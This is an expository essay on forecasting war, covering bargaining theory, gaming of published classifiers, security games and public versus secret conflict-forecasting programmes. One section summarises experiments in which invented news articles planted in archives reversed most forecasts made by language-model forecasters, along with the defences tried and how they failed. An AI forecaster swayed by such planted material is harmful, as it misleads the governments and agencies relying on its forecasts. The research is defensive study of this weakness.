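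A deal is possible even if the forecast only partly persuades the two governments. The gap between their estimates of A's chance of winning has to fall from 0.3 to below 0.2, the combined cost of war. That happens if each government moves a little more than a third of the way towards the forecast.

A shared forecast can keep the peace even if it is wrong. If A's true chance of winning is 0.7 but both governments believe it is 0.5, they will still settle, and the peace can last until A's generals find out that they could have won more. What each government believes about the other also matters. Suppose A has read the forecast and wrongly assumes that B has read and accepted it, when B never saw it or thinks it is propaganda. A may demand 0.6, expecting B to accept, and B will refuse because it will concede at most 0.5. If A had known what B believed, it would have settled for 0.5.

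Whether a model could bring two rival governments' estimates of their chances in a war closer together depends on why they disagree. Rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces disagreement between fully rational governments to private information, such as secret weapons or an ally's promises. Both governments could gain by pooling what they know, but a weak state would claim to be strong, and a strong one might lose its advantage by explaining how it planned to win.

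Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved, but it could not prove this to the Russians without endangering its plan. A forecast made from public data would not have included this secret information.

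A public model seems more useful when governments have the same facts but reason about them differently. Fearon thought such differences in reasoning might turn out to be the more important cause of disagreements about relative power. His evidence was that he knew of no clear case in an international crisis where leaders lowered their estimate of their own military chances because the other side refused to back down. This is also a reason to doubt that they would do so because of a model.

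### Forecasting whether a rival is bluffing

Governments can agree on who would win and still fight, if one doesn't know how much the other is willing to suffer. Suppose A and B both put A's chance of winning at 0.5, and A values its losses from war at 0.1 of the disputed province. B values its own losses at either 0.1 or 0.4, and A thinks these equally likely. A can demand 0.6 of the province, which B will always accept, or 0.9, which B will accept only if it values its losses at 0.4. The larger demand is worth 0.65 to A on average, so A makes it, and war follows half the time.

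B can't solve this by announcing its cost, because it would claim a cost of 0.1 even if its true cost were 0.4. In Fearon's model, only costly signals, such as mobilising troops, can change the risk of war, and they can raise it. Fearon describes this problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

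A trustworthy forecast of B's resolve would prevent the war, even if only A saw it. A would demand 0.6 of the province from a tough B and 0.9 from a weak one, and B would accept either way. A would get all of the benefit, because B would end up with exactly what war would have given it. If A had thought B 70 per cent likely to be tough, it would have demanded 0.6 anyway to avoid the risk of war. In that case the forecast would prevent no war, and a weak B would lose 0.3 of the province because of it. Governments therefore have good reason to obstruct forecasts of their own resolve, including some that would prevent war.

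### How a shared forecast can make war

Fearon's other main explanation for war doesn't require the rivals to disagree about how a war would go. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's, so owning it forever is worth 10. Each side loses 0.5 by fighting, and the winner keeps everything. B has an even chance of winning today, but an accurate forecast shows that its chance will fall to 0.2 next year and stay there.

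If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5. If it waits, A can offer it at most all of this year's value, which is 1. From next year on, B's chance of winning would be only 0.2, so war would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5 to B, and A will offer no more than that. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, so B attacks. With these numbers, a fall to 0.43 in a single year would also make B attack, but a fall to 0.44 would not.

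Both governments would prefer to split the annual value equally for ever, which is worth 5 to each. But A can't promise to keep to the split once it is stronger. B attacks because it would have to accept bad peace terms next year, not because it fears that A will attack it then. More accurate information only makes this prospect clearer.

If B had expected the balance of power to stay the same, it would have accepted 0.45 this year. It would then have discovered its weakness too late and got 1.8 in total, while A got 8.2. Secrecy preserves the peace here but leaves B worse off. The table compares this case with the earlier one in which both governments were overconfident.

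| Who has the forecast | Both overconfident | B's power about to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No deal possible | Peace: A gets 8.2, B gets 1.8 |
| Both | Deals from 0.4 to 0.6 | War: 4.5 each |
| A alone | Deals from 0.4 to 0.5 | Peace: A gets 8.2, B gets 1.8 |
| B alone | One deal, at exactly 0.6 | War: 4.5 each |

When both rivals are overconfident, giving the forecast to A alone leaves more room for a deal than giving it to B alone, because A's estimate was further off. When B's power is about to fall, whether there is war depends on whether B finds out. War would follow if an ally sent B the forecast as a favour or if A's own staff leaked it.

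The prediction of war depends on A being unable to limit itself. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give up some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let their rivals gain some too, as a case of this. In the example, if A held B's chance at about 0.45, B could be content with peace and A would get 5.5. That is better for A than the 4.5 it gets if attacked, but worse than the 8.2 it gets by rising unnoticed. A would therefore rather stay quiet unless it thought a leak was more than 73 per cent likely. Publishing the forecast early might push A to agree to limit its forces, as long as B could verify the limits and A could act before B attacked.

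The historical evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the fear made them more willing to take risks but probably didn't cause the war on its own. They could also see that Russia was growing without a predictive model. A published forecast can change a rival's decision only if it adds to what the rival already believes.

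### Warnings of attack and the temptation to strike first

A forecast of an imminent attack is more dangerous when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A would win 65 per cent of the wars it starts and 40 per cent of the wars that B starts, and each side's losses from fighting equal 0.1 of the province's value. A needs at least 0.55 of the province to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 0.5. No split satisfies both, although both would prefer many splits to war. Fearon shows that this happens whenever the advantage of striking first, here 0.25, is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 0.2.

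If both sides had reliable warning of an attack, surprise would be less valuable. If A's chances of winning became 55 per cent when attacking and 45 per cent when attacked, both governments would accept any split that gave A between 45 and 55 per cent. But if A alone had a forecast of when B's forces would be least ready, A would gain more by attacking first.

A public warning can also start the war it predicts, just as a forecast of a bank failure can cause a run. Suppose A and B now divide the province equally, and a war would cost each of them a tenth of the province's value. A wins 58 per cent of the wars it starts, 42 per cent of those B starts and half of those in which both attack at once. If B stays peaceful, A gets 0.5 from peace and 0.48 from attacking. If B attacks, A gets 0.32 by waiting and 0.40 by attacking too. A therefore does better to attack once it thinks there is more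 than a 20 per cent chance that B will, and B is in the same position. If both believe a published forecast that puts each side's chance of attacking at 25 per cent, both attack.

Fearon would probably not worry much about this last case. He thinks that two governments that both prefer peace, and fear only that the other will attack out of fear, should be able to resolve this by talking. He also doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he finds no sign that they thought someone would always want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage reduces the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes bluffing and miscalculation more dangerous.

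### What AI prediction might change

Most recent work on AI and international stability consists of arguments about the future. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with senior American national security figures and others. They wrote that AI could now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. They did not test what governments do with such forecasts, and their interviews showed deep uncertainty rather than agreement.

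They reach much the same conclusion as Fearon about preventive war. A country's belief that it has time to respond to a rival's progress in AI is stabilising, whereas fear that the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage makes preventive war attractive. They therefore distinguish between AI that improves gradually with more resources and AI whose abilities jump. Fearon's model supports this distinction, because B attacks if its chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in one year, but if it falls by 0.06 a year for five years, A can always offer B enough to keep the peace. A forecast of steady decline might therefore be safe to publish when a forecast of sudden decline is not, even if B ends up equally weak.

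*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it. This conclusion depends on rivals expecting the breakthrough, because otherwise they would have no reason to attack in advance. A false forecast could also give them a reason if they believed it.

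Pruet and colleagues also ask whether AI will shorten the time for which governments can keep secrets. They separate social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological ones, such as a trick in weapons physics. A model might guess ministers' deliberations from patterns in their behaviour, or rediscover the physics without any spying. Governments would then have less of the private information that, according to Fearon, makes rational governments overconfident or lets them bluff. Pruet and colleagues also worry that AI-accelerated research on sensors could expose nuclear missile submarines, which deter an attack because an enemy can't find and destroy them first.

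They see the same ambiguity in better awareness generally, which can keep a government from attacking out of fear but can also make it confident enough to seek victory. They don't settle when revealing a hidden capability is stabilising. Fearon's model gives part of an answer. Revealing strength helps if the rival is overconfident and the strength would survive being revealed, as Japan's plan in 1904 would not have.

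In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested how language models reason about a war in progress, using the Middle East conflict that broke out at the end of February 2026, after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check, giving the models only news that was public at each moment. The models often reasoned well about incentives and deterrence. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signalling among many actors, which a forecaster would need to understand to tell a threat from a bluff. Li and colleagues did not study whether anyone in the conflict would have acted on the answers.

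They also found that the models' early accounts leaned towards rapid containment of the conflict, and later ones towards a longer war of attrition. If both governments in a dispute relied on such models, they might agree about who would win but both wrongly expect a short war. If each therefore put its cost of fighting at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the range of acceptable deals would shrink from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.55, and a difference of just over 0.1 between their estimates of A's chances would be enough to rule out a deal.

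## What happens when the people being predicted can study the model

A government that knows how a rival's forecasting model works can change the evidence the model uses, as well as react to its forecasts. Fraudsters, smugglers and spammers can do the same once they learn how a detection model identifies them. This is a kind of performative prediction, since publishing the model changes the data, but here the people who react want the model to give a particular answer whether or not it is true.

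### How a published rule can allow for gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school published a rule that admitted children on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads. Once people aim for a measure, it stops being a good one, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

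Their model is a game in which the school first publishes its admission rule. Each family then decides whether to change what the school sees, at a cost the school knows. A family makes a change only if it costs less than admission is worth to them. The school wants to judge children by what their homes were like before families reacted, and it can anticipate those reactions when choosing its rule.

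Suppose children from homes with more than 100 books do well, and every family values admission at the price of 40 books. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, families with between 60 and 100 books will buy enough to qualify. If the cut-off is 140, only families that started with more than 100 books will have or buy enough to qualify, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted, even though everyone knows the rule.

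Families with between 100 and 140 books pay for this accuracy, because they have to buy more just to prove what was already true. The school would reject the child of a poor family that started with 115 books and could afford only 20 more. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds the same trade-off in general, using American credit scores as a case study. The more an institution protects its rule against gaming, the wider the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups becomes.

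The school also has to know how much money or effort it takes to game its rule. Hardt and colleagues prove that a good rule is quick to compute for one natural class of cost functions, including one based on the price of books, but that in general even an approximately optimal rule can be intractable. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers can easily change some features of a message, but a message meant to spread malware is useless without its link. Hardt and colleagues calculated how spammers would react rather than observing it, and their rule beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and they had only rough estimates of how hard it was. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) provides evidence from real people. It estimates how hard different behaviours are to fake, and in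 a large field experiment in Kenya its rules, which were designed to hold up even when fully public, did better than standard ones.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts of an attack. Suppose a neighbour attacks in 10 per cent of tense months. It makes hostile speeches before 80 per cent of its attacks and in 20 per cent of other months, so a speech raises the predicted risk to 31 per cent. It moves field hospitals to the border before 60 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of other months, so the hospitals raise the predicted risk to 57 per cent. If the neighbour learns how the model works, it can tone down its speeches before an attack, and they will no longer help predict one. To hide the hospitals, it would have to attack without them. It could also move them as a bluff, but that costs money, and Fearon thought costly signals were the only ones a rival should believe.

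### When hiding the rule makes it less accurate

Hardt and colleagues call keeping the rule secret "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. In Germany, for example, campaigners collected people's credit records to reverse-engineer the secret scoring formula of SCHUFA, a credit agency. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people have worked out the rule only roughly. It defines the "price of opacity" as the rise in a rule's error rate when people have to guess the rule instead of reading it.

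Suppose the school keeps its cut-off of 140 books but doesn't announce it, and parents compare notes and conclude that it is 130. Families that started with between 90 and 130 books buy enough to reach 130, and the school turns them all away. It wrongly rejects every child from a home that started with between 100 and 140 books, although the parents' guess was off by only ten. A guess of 150 would do less damage, because families with more than 110 books would reach 150 and get in, and only those with 100 to 110 would wrongly give up.

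Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a decision rule secret raises the error rate (a positive "price of opacity") if secrecy changes the decision for more than twice as many people as the open rule gets wrong. Suppose the open rule is wrong about 5 per cent of people and secrecy changes the decision for 12 per cent. At most 5 of those 12 points can be corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

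They also ran simulations on 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, a website where people lend to each other, treating Prosper's own risk scores as the truth. Secrecy reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and by about 4 when each applicant had seen 4,096. When the rule was secret and applicants had few examples to learn from, about half of the good applicants whom the open rule would have approved were rejected. People with few social connections were especially disadvantaged because they had fewer friends' applications to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related research in which unequal access to such examples makes decisions unfair between groups.

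Secrecy does not always backfire. Ghalme and colleagues found cases where the price of opacity is negative, and a lender that could predict how applicants would guess could adjust its rule to match. In their model, secrecy does harm when deserving people misjudge what they need to do. With fraud filters, most honest customers never try to look honest, and a fraudster who misjudges the filter gets caught, as the bank wants. So the result seems a strong argument against secret credit scores but a weak one against secret fraud filters.

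### Why a detection rule is not like a cipher

Cryptographers have long warned against relying on secret methods. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Under this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key needs to be secret. Any expert can then look for flaws in the method, and a user whose key leaks can choose another at once.

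A leaked detection rule is harder to replace than a leaked cipher key. The key is a random string that contains no information about the world, so any other random string would work as well. A fraud rule works because it describes how fraudsters behave. If it leaks, the bank needs a different description that is about as accurate, and retraining on the same fraud cases will mostly produce the same rule again. Anyone with a copy of a fixed rule can also work out in advance what it will decide about them.

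An owner can stop people who have studied its model from fully predicting its decisions by making part of each decision random. Suppose an insurer can investigate 100 of the 1,000 claims it receives each day. If it always picks the 100 its model rates riskiest, a fraudster who has the model can keep a claim just below the cutoff and never face an investigation. If the insurer instead takes the riskiest 60 and draws another 40 at random from the rest, that fraudster has about a 4 per cent chance of being caught. The insurer can publish this procedure, as long as it makes a new draw each day and keeps it secret. But a 4 per cent risk deters a calculating fraudster only if getting caught costs more than 22 times what a successful claim brings in. The insurer also catches fewer careless fraudsters, because it investigates fewer of the claims its model rates riskiest.

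### Publishing a patrol policy and publishing the roster

Randomness is most useful when a defender has too few guards to cover every target. Suppose a successful attack on an airport causes a loss of 3 at the terminal or 1 at the car park. The airport has one guard, who can cover one site each day and stops any attack there. If he covers the terminal with probability p, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) from an attack on the terminal and p from an attack on the car park. An attacker who knows p will choose the target with the larger expected loss, so the airport should make the two equal. That gives p = 0.75 and an expected loss of 0.75.

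Publishing these probabilities does not harm the airport. Both targets have an expected value of 0.75 to the attacker, so studying the policy gives him no advantage over picking a target by coin toss. Publishing the roster doubles the expected loss to 1.5, because the attacker hits the car park for 1 on the 75 per cent of days when the guard is at the terminal, and the terminal for 3 on the other days. If the airport knows its roster will always leak, it should keep the guard at the terminal every day and accept a loss of 1.

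| What the attacker knows | Guard at the terminal on 75% of days | Guard always at the terminal |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities only | 0.75 | 1 |
| Each day's roster | 1.5 | 1 |

The random policy is still better as long as the chance of the roster leaking on any given day is below one in three.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a policy first and the attacker chooses a target after studying it. The defender sometimes gains from being studied. Suppose the attacker only wants headlines and values both targets equally, while the airport's possible losses are still 3 at the terminal and 1 at the car park. If neither side can see the other's policy, in the stable outcome the guard splits his time evenly and the attacker chooses the terminal a quarter of the time, for an average loss of 0.75. If the airport announces that the guard will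 be at the terminal 51 per cent of the time, the attacker goes to the car park and the average loss falls to 0.51. This works only if the attacker believes the announcement or can check it by watching.

Airports have used systems built on such games, including ARMOR at Los Angeles International Airport and GUARDS at airports more widely. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) point out that the deployed systems assumed an attacker who knows the probabilities but can't see any of the day's assignments, and they calculate what happens if a little of the roster leaks. In their example, two guards protect four targets, and the defender breaks even on average if nothing leaks. If the guards cover the targets in two fixed pairs, an attacker who can see whether one particular target has a guard can work out the whole roster, and the defender loses 1.33 on average.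 Varying the pairs, while guarding each target as often as before, cuts the loss to 0.89. The best policy cuts it to 0.33 by always guarding the target that the attacker can see, so that seeing it doesn't help him predict the others.

Xu and colleagues also show that computing the best roster is intractable in general once information leaks, but manageable if only information about a few targets can leak. These results come from theory and simulation, and an airport that suffers no attacks can't easily tell whether its roster deterred anyone.

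The distinction between a policy and its daily output also applies to predictive models. A police force that plans patrols with a model could publish how it turns forecasts into patrol probabilities and keep each night's patrols secret. A bank with a fixed fraud rule can't publish the rule and keep its output secret, because anyone who has the rule can compute the output.

### Planting false news for AI forecasters

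An AI forecaster that searches the news relies on articles that almost anyone can write. Lee and colleagues thought AI forecasts would be harder to manipulate directly than prediction markets, where people bet on events and a rich trader can try to push the price. But they warned that people could still publish misleading web pages for the AI to find. Two experiments in 2026 tested this by planting fake articles in stored copies of the news, not on the live web.

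In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested how invented articles affect forecasters built on small open-weight models, using 500 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark and an archive of 17.4 million articles. Among forecasts that an article could push across the 50 per cent line, one invented article per question did so in 56 per cent of cases, and five did so in 69 to 73 per cent. The main forecaster's Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37. Five neutral articles on the same topic also flipped about a quarter of forecasts, so the false content did not cause all of the effect. In one case, five invented articles raised the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency firm Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15 to 95 per cent. Attributing the articles to a major news agency rather than an obscure website made no difference.

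These were poor forecasters to begin with. Only 15 per cent of the events happened, so answering "15 per cent" every time would have scored 0.13, better than any of them.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested much stronger models from five companies on 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets. They assumed an attacker who knew only the question, not the forecaster's answer. Showing a model one invented article reversed 82 per cent of the share-price forecasts and 74 per cent of the prediction-market forecasts that had pointed the other way. The figure was 88 per cent for political questions and 51 per cent for sport. A real new article changed forecasts only about a third as often.

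Searching more thoroughly made forecasters more likely to find a planted article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems, the AIA Forecaster and one from Elon Musk's company xAI, from published descriptions, so the live products might behave differently. Both systems run many searches and combine several forecasts. On share prices, they found the planted article in about 90 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent for a forecaster that searched once. On political questions, the two systems reversed 63 and 74 per cent of forecasts that had opposed the planted article, compared with 31 per cent for the simple forecaster.

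The models could not reliably distinguish invented news from real news, because both described events after the models' training ended. When Zhang and Stadie showed them one article at a time, the models labelled 98 per cent of the invented articles as fake, but also 46 per cent of the real ones.

An owner who checks only average accuracy might never notice the attack. On share prices, the forecasters got the direction right 48 per cent of the time without the planted article and 52 per cent with it. But accuracy fell from 50 to 15 per cent when the article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46 to 86 per cent when it pointed the right way. The two effects roughly cancelled out because the attacker didn't know which way prices would move either. A government hiding its own plan to start a war would know the truth, so its planted stories would always point the wrong way and make forecasts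 of that war worse.

Zhang and Stadie also tried two of the strongest published defences. One uses a model to remove articles that look invented, which cut reversals from 74 to 23 per cent but threw away a third of the genuine news. The other splits the archive into eight parts, makes a forecast from each and takes the median, so that a single article can affect only one forecast. That cut reversals from 82 to 14 per cent. Simple changes to the attack defeated each defence when it was used alone. Together, the two withstood four planted articles but not sixteen. They also changed 29 per cent of decisions when nobody was attacking, though some of those would have changed anyway if the forecaster had been run again. Splitting the archive also requires control over it, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have.

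Keeping a model's weights secret gives little protection against these attacks, because neither one depended on having them. Lu and Zhang's articles also worked on a forecaster from a different family than the model that wrote them. Access to the forecaster would still help an attacker, who could test drafts in private until one worked. Both attacks did require knowing the question. An intelligence agency can keep its questions secret, although a rival planning an invasion can guess that somebody is asking about it. A public forecasting site has to post its questions, so its best protection is probably to check where each article came from. Lu and Zhang found that accepting only approved publishers stopped the planted articles completely unless they carried forged publisher names. The check therefore has to use something that outsiders can't forge, such as a digitally signed news feed.

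## Public and secret forecasting of war and political violence

University researchers publish forecasts of war every month and accept the risk that somebody will plant false news to change them. Governments forecast many of the same events but usually keep the questions and answers secret. The public forecasts are much easier to evaluate because anyone can compare them with what happened.

### How a public early-warning system works

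VIEWS begins each month by collecting data. A central input is the count of deaths in organised violence from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which releases provisional figures within about a month. VIEWS adds events recorded by ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence and protests, and figures that change more slowly, such as population, infant mortality and school enrolment. It runs several models on these data and combines their forecasts, which tends to cancel out some of their errors. According to Uppsala University, the combined forecasts cover every country, plus grid cells within Africa and the Middle East.

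The team posts the forecasts on its website and later scores them against UCDP's death counts. It also distributes them through the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a UN site for sharing data about crises. In 2025, more than 2,300 people downloaded VIEWS data there, over 5,500 times in total, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders.

Conflictforecast.org relies more on the news. Mueller and colleagues give older coverage less weight, so a month's articles count for 80 per cent of their original weight one month later and 64 per cent after two. Every month they publish national forecasts, for the next 3 and 12 months, of whether anyone will die in political violence, whether deaths will pass their threshold for armed conflict, and how many people will die relative to population. A 12-month armed conflict forecast of 20 per cent means a 20 per cent chance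 that deaths will pass the threshold at some point in the coming year. The forecasts based on news alone appear in the first week of the month, and those that also use past violence appear after the 20th, when UCDP's new figures arrive. The system doesn't forecast invasions of one country by another.

### How accurate the public forecasts have been

Mueller and colleagues tested their method on past periods, using only earlier data. For example, they forecast the first three months of 2015 with data from before 2015. The version that uses past violence did well overall at forecasting armed conflict in the next 12 months. If it caught 50 of every 100 outbreaks, it would raise at most about 12 false alarms. But many of those outbreaks were in countries that had recently been at war. For outbreaks after more than five years of peace, catching 20 of every 100 would mean about 80 false alarms.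 Warnings would be most useful in these cases, because there is still time to prevent a war that few people expect.

The news-only model is better at predicting changes in violence but worse at predicting when the level will stay the same. It predicted 82 per cent of escalations over the next three months, compared with 71 per cent for the model that also uses past violence. But it was right in only 52 per cent of the cases in which the level of violence stayed the same, compared with 87 per cent for the other model, and those made up 89 per cent of all cases. Publishing both models lets an aid agency that can tolerate false alarms use the news-only model, while a finance ministry that can't tolerate them uses the other.

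Testing a model on past years is a weaker test than publishing a forecast and waiting, because the researchers already know which wars happened when they design the model. In *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) checked forecasts that Hegre's group had made in 2011 against what happened from 2010 to 2018, and concluded that they were "meaningful and reasonably accurate". The model was better at predicting major conflicts than minor ones, and it missed some broad regional shifts. The 2011 forecasts had included an especially strong decline in conflict in Western Asia and North Africa, where wars then broke out in Syria, Libya and Yemen. Hegre et al. (2020) found that the VIEWS forecasts published between July 2018 and December 2019 performed well compared with tests on 2015 to 2017.

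PRIO reported that VIEWS had correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. These results mean little without a comparison, because wars tend to continue and copying the previous year's list would also get many right. VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026, less than half of the 59,600 that UCDP recorded in 2025. PRIO says that the model allows for the war ending and that its forecasts tend to be conservative. The single number doesn't show whether the model predicts a smaller war or assigns a roughly even chance to peace.

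### Forecasting competitions

The VIEWS team has run two competitions in which outside researchers forecast deaths in armed conflict. For the first, entrants had until September 2020 to forecast how the death toll in African countries and grid cells would change between October 2020 and March 2021. According to *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022), a committee independent of the organisers and entrants judged the results. A forecast that combined all the entries did significantly better than the average entry.

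The organisers have given two rather different accounts of how the individual entries did. *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) reports that models could predict changes better than a baseline. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) says that on common measures most of the models did worse than one that always predicted no change. Both can be true if a few entries beat the baseline and most didn't. A forecast of no change is hard to beat because it is usually right.

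In the second competition, thirteen teams forecast a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities instead of a single number. This matters because a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths and a 60 per cent chance of 2 deaths both average 1.2, but only the first indicates a risk of a massacre. The teams had to submit their forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 by late June 2024, and PRIO (2024) put them all on a public dashboard, so nobody could quietly revise a forecast later.

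The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, which is the Brier score worked out for every possible death toll and added up. Lower scores are better. Hegre and colleagues illustrate it with two forecasters. The first gives a 90 per cent chance of no deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 101. The second gives even chances of no deaths and 120. If nobody dies, the first forecaster scores about 1 and the second 30. If 101 people die, the first scores about 82 and the second 30 again. When the two outcomes are equally common, the second forecaster has the better average score. But if 101 people die in only one case in ten, the first averages about 9 and the second 30. The first forecaster should score better in that case, because her probabilities were right.

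### What publication has made possible

Because VIEWS publishes its forecasts, rival researchers can try to beat them. Von der Maase found that his neural network identified violent places better than the 2020 version of VIEWS, although VIEWS also used political and economic data. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compared another model with forecasts that VIEWS had actually issued for four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023, and *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) used VIEWS as its benchmark for August 2024 to July 2025. New models have an advantage in these comparisons because their designers choose the test. *The geometry of conflict* notes that VIEWS is built to forecast 36 months ahead, not six. Still, researchers could not have made any of these comparisons with a secret system, and *The geometry of conflict* calls VIEWS one of the few models with public monthly forecasts for individual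 grid cells.

Publication also lets users see how much the systems differ. Rød and colleagues compared the openness, main settings and forecasts of early-warning systems. The settings varied considerably, but the lists of highest-risk countries overlapped significantly. The overlap gives some reason to trust the lists, though it may only reflect ongoing wars that every system detects. It also weakens the case for keeping such a list secret, since anyone could get most of it elsewhere.

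Some publishers of conflict forecasts disclose their errors. ACLED releases forecasts for the next six months together with the accuracy of its earlier ones. The World Resources Institute warns in *Conflict Forecast* (2024) that half of the conflicts its tool predicts don't happen. A ministry that buys a secret forecast may never see comparable accuracy figures.

There is much less evidence that public forecasts lead to better decisions. PRIO knows that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS, but says it rarely learns how, because the subject is politically sensitive. The clearest exception is its work with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which is developing a fund that would release money early when a conflict index signals trouble. The fund had not launched when PRIO reported in February 2026. An automatic payout would give potential recipients a reason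 to manipulate the index.

People threatened by violence have been even less involved in these systems. PRIO rated itself two out of five for involving local and national groups, and its main example was a workshop on the peace process in Yemen. Anyone with an internet connection can look up a risk map, but a phone call might be more useful to a village leader.

### What governments have forecast in private

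The CIA began funding the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics, in 1994. In 2010 its researchers published a model that used only four variables to distinguish countries heading for serious instability from stable ones two years ahead, with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Because serious instability is rare, the model still produced many false alarms. If 4 of 160 countries are heading for serious instability, a model that correctly classifies 80 per cent of each group will flag about 3 of them and 31 stable countries. The method and much of the data were public, but the task force's current country forecasts went to the government.

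The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007. Its software extracted records of who did what to whom from news stories, and models used these records to forecast rebellions and other crises for American military commands. The public could access the event records from 2015 on, but not the forecasts. The records ended in 2023, and Mueller and colleagues name the Polecat database as the task force's more recent source.

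DARPA also planned a public forecasting system, the Policy Analysis Market, which would have let people trade contracts on the political, economic and military future of eight Middle Eastern countries at prices anyone could see. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked it as a way to bet on terrorism. Its website had given the assassination of Yasser Arafat as an example of something to bet on. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before any trading began. Critics worried that a terrorist could profit from his own attack, though the stakes were to be small and unusual trading might have exposed him. A harder problem was that he could have used the public prices to see whether anyone expected the attack.

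In 2010 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, announced its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, in which teams competed to find the best way of collecting and combining people's forecasts of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited and trained thousands of volunteers and grouped the most accurate as superforecasters. When combining forecasts, it gave more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often, then moved the result further from 50 per cent, because each person knows only some of the evidence and an average is usually too close to 50 per cent. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) uses a version of this adjustment that turns a combined forecast of 70 per cent into 78 per cent.

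Martin repeats the well-known claim that the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were more accurate than professional analysts who had access to classified information. That claim compares the project's best formula for combining forecasts with the prices on a market where analysts traded. When the project ran its own market, its volunteers did only about as well as the analysts. Part of the advantage therefore came from the formula, which an agency could apply to its own staff's forecasts in secret. The project released its data after the tournament. Martin used 694,442 of those forecasts, from 9,480 people, to test newer methods and found that none beat the old formula.

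Researchers also used the analysts' market, on the intelligence agencies' classified network, to check the accuracy of ordinary intelligence reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared its prices with reports on the same questions. Since the reports seldom gave numbers, five analysts who hadn't written them estimated the probabilities they implied. Measured this way, the market was significantly more accurate. The Canadian defence researcher David Mandel replied in 2019 that the same five analysts' personal forecasts were as accurate as the market, and slightly more accurate after they had read the reports. Their estimates of what a report implied also closely followed their own opinions. The study may therefore show that vague reports are hard to score. To find out how good the reports were, researchers would need the analysts who wrote them to record their own probabilities.

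The market closed in 2020, the year the British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a similar platform for officials. By April 2021, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had used it to make more than 10,000 forecasts. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, runs a forecasting initiative that advises the US government but publishes its questions and combined forecasts online. According to Martin, both were still running in January 2026.

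| Programme | What the public could see | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Political Instability Task Force | Methods and past data | Moved on to Polecat event data |
| ICEWS | Event records from 2015 | Event records ended in 2023 |
| Policy Analysis Market | Prices, had it opened | Cancelled in July 2003 |
| ACE tournament | Methods, then volunteers' forecasts | Ended in 2015 |
| US intelligence prediction market | Later studies of its accuracy | Closed in 2020 |
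| Cosmic Bazaar | Its size and purpose | Continuing |
| RAND forecasting initiative | Questions and combined forecasts | Continuing |

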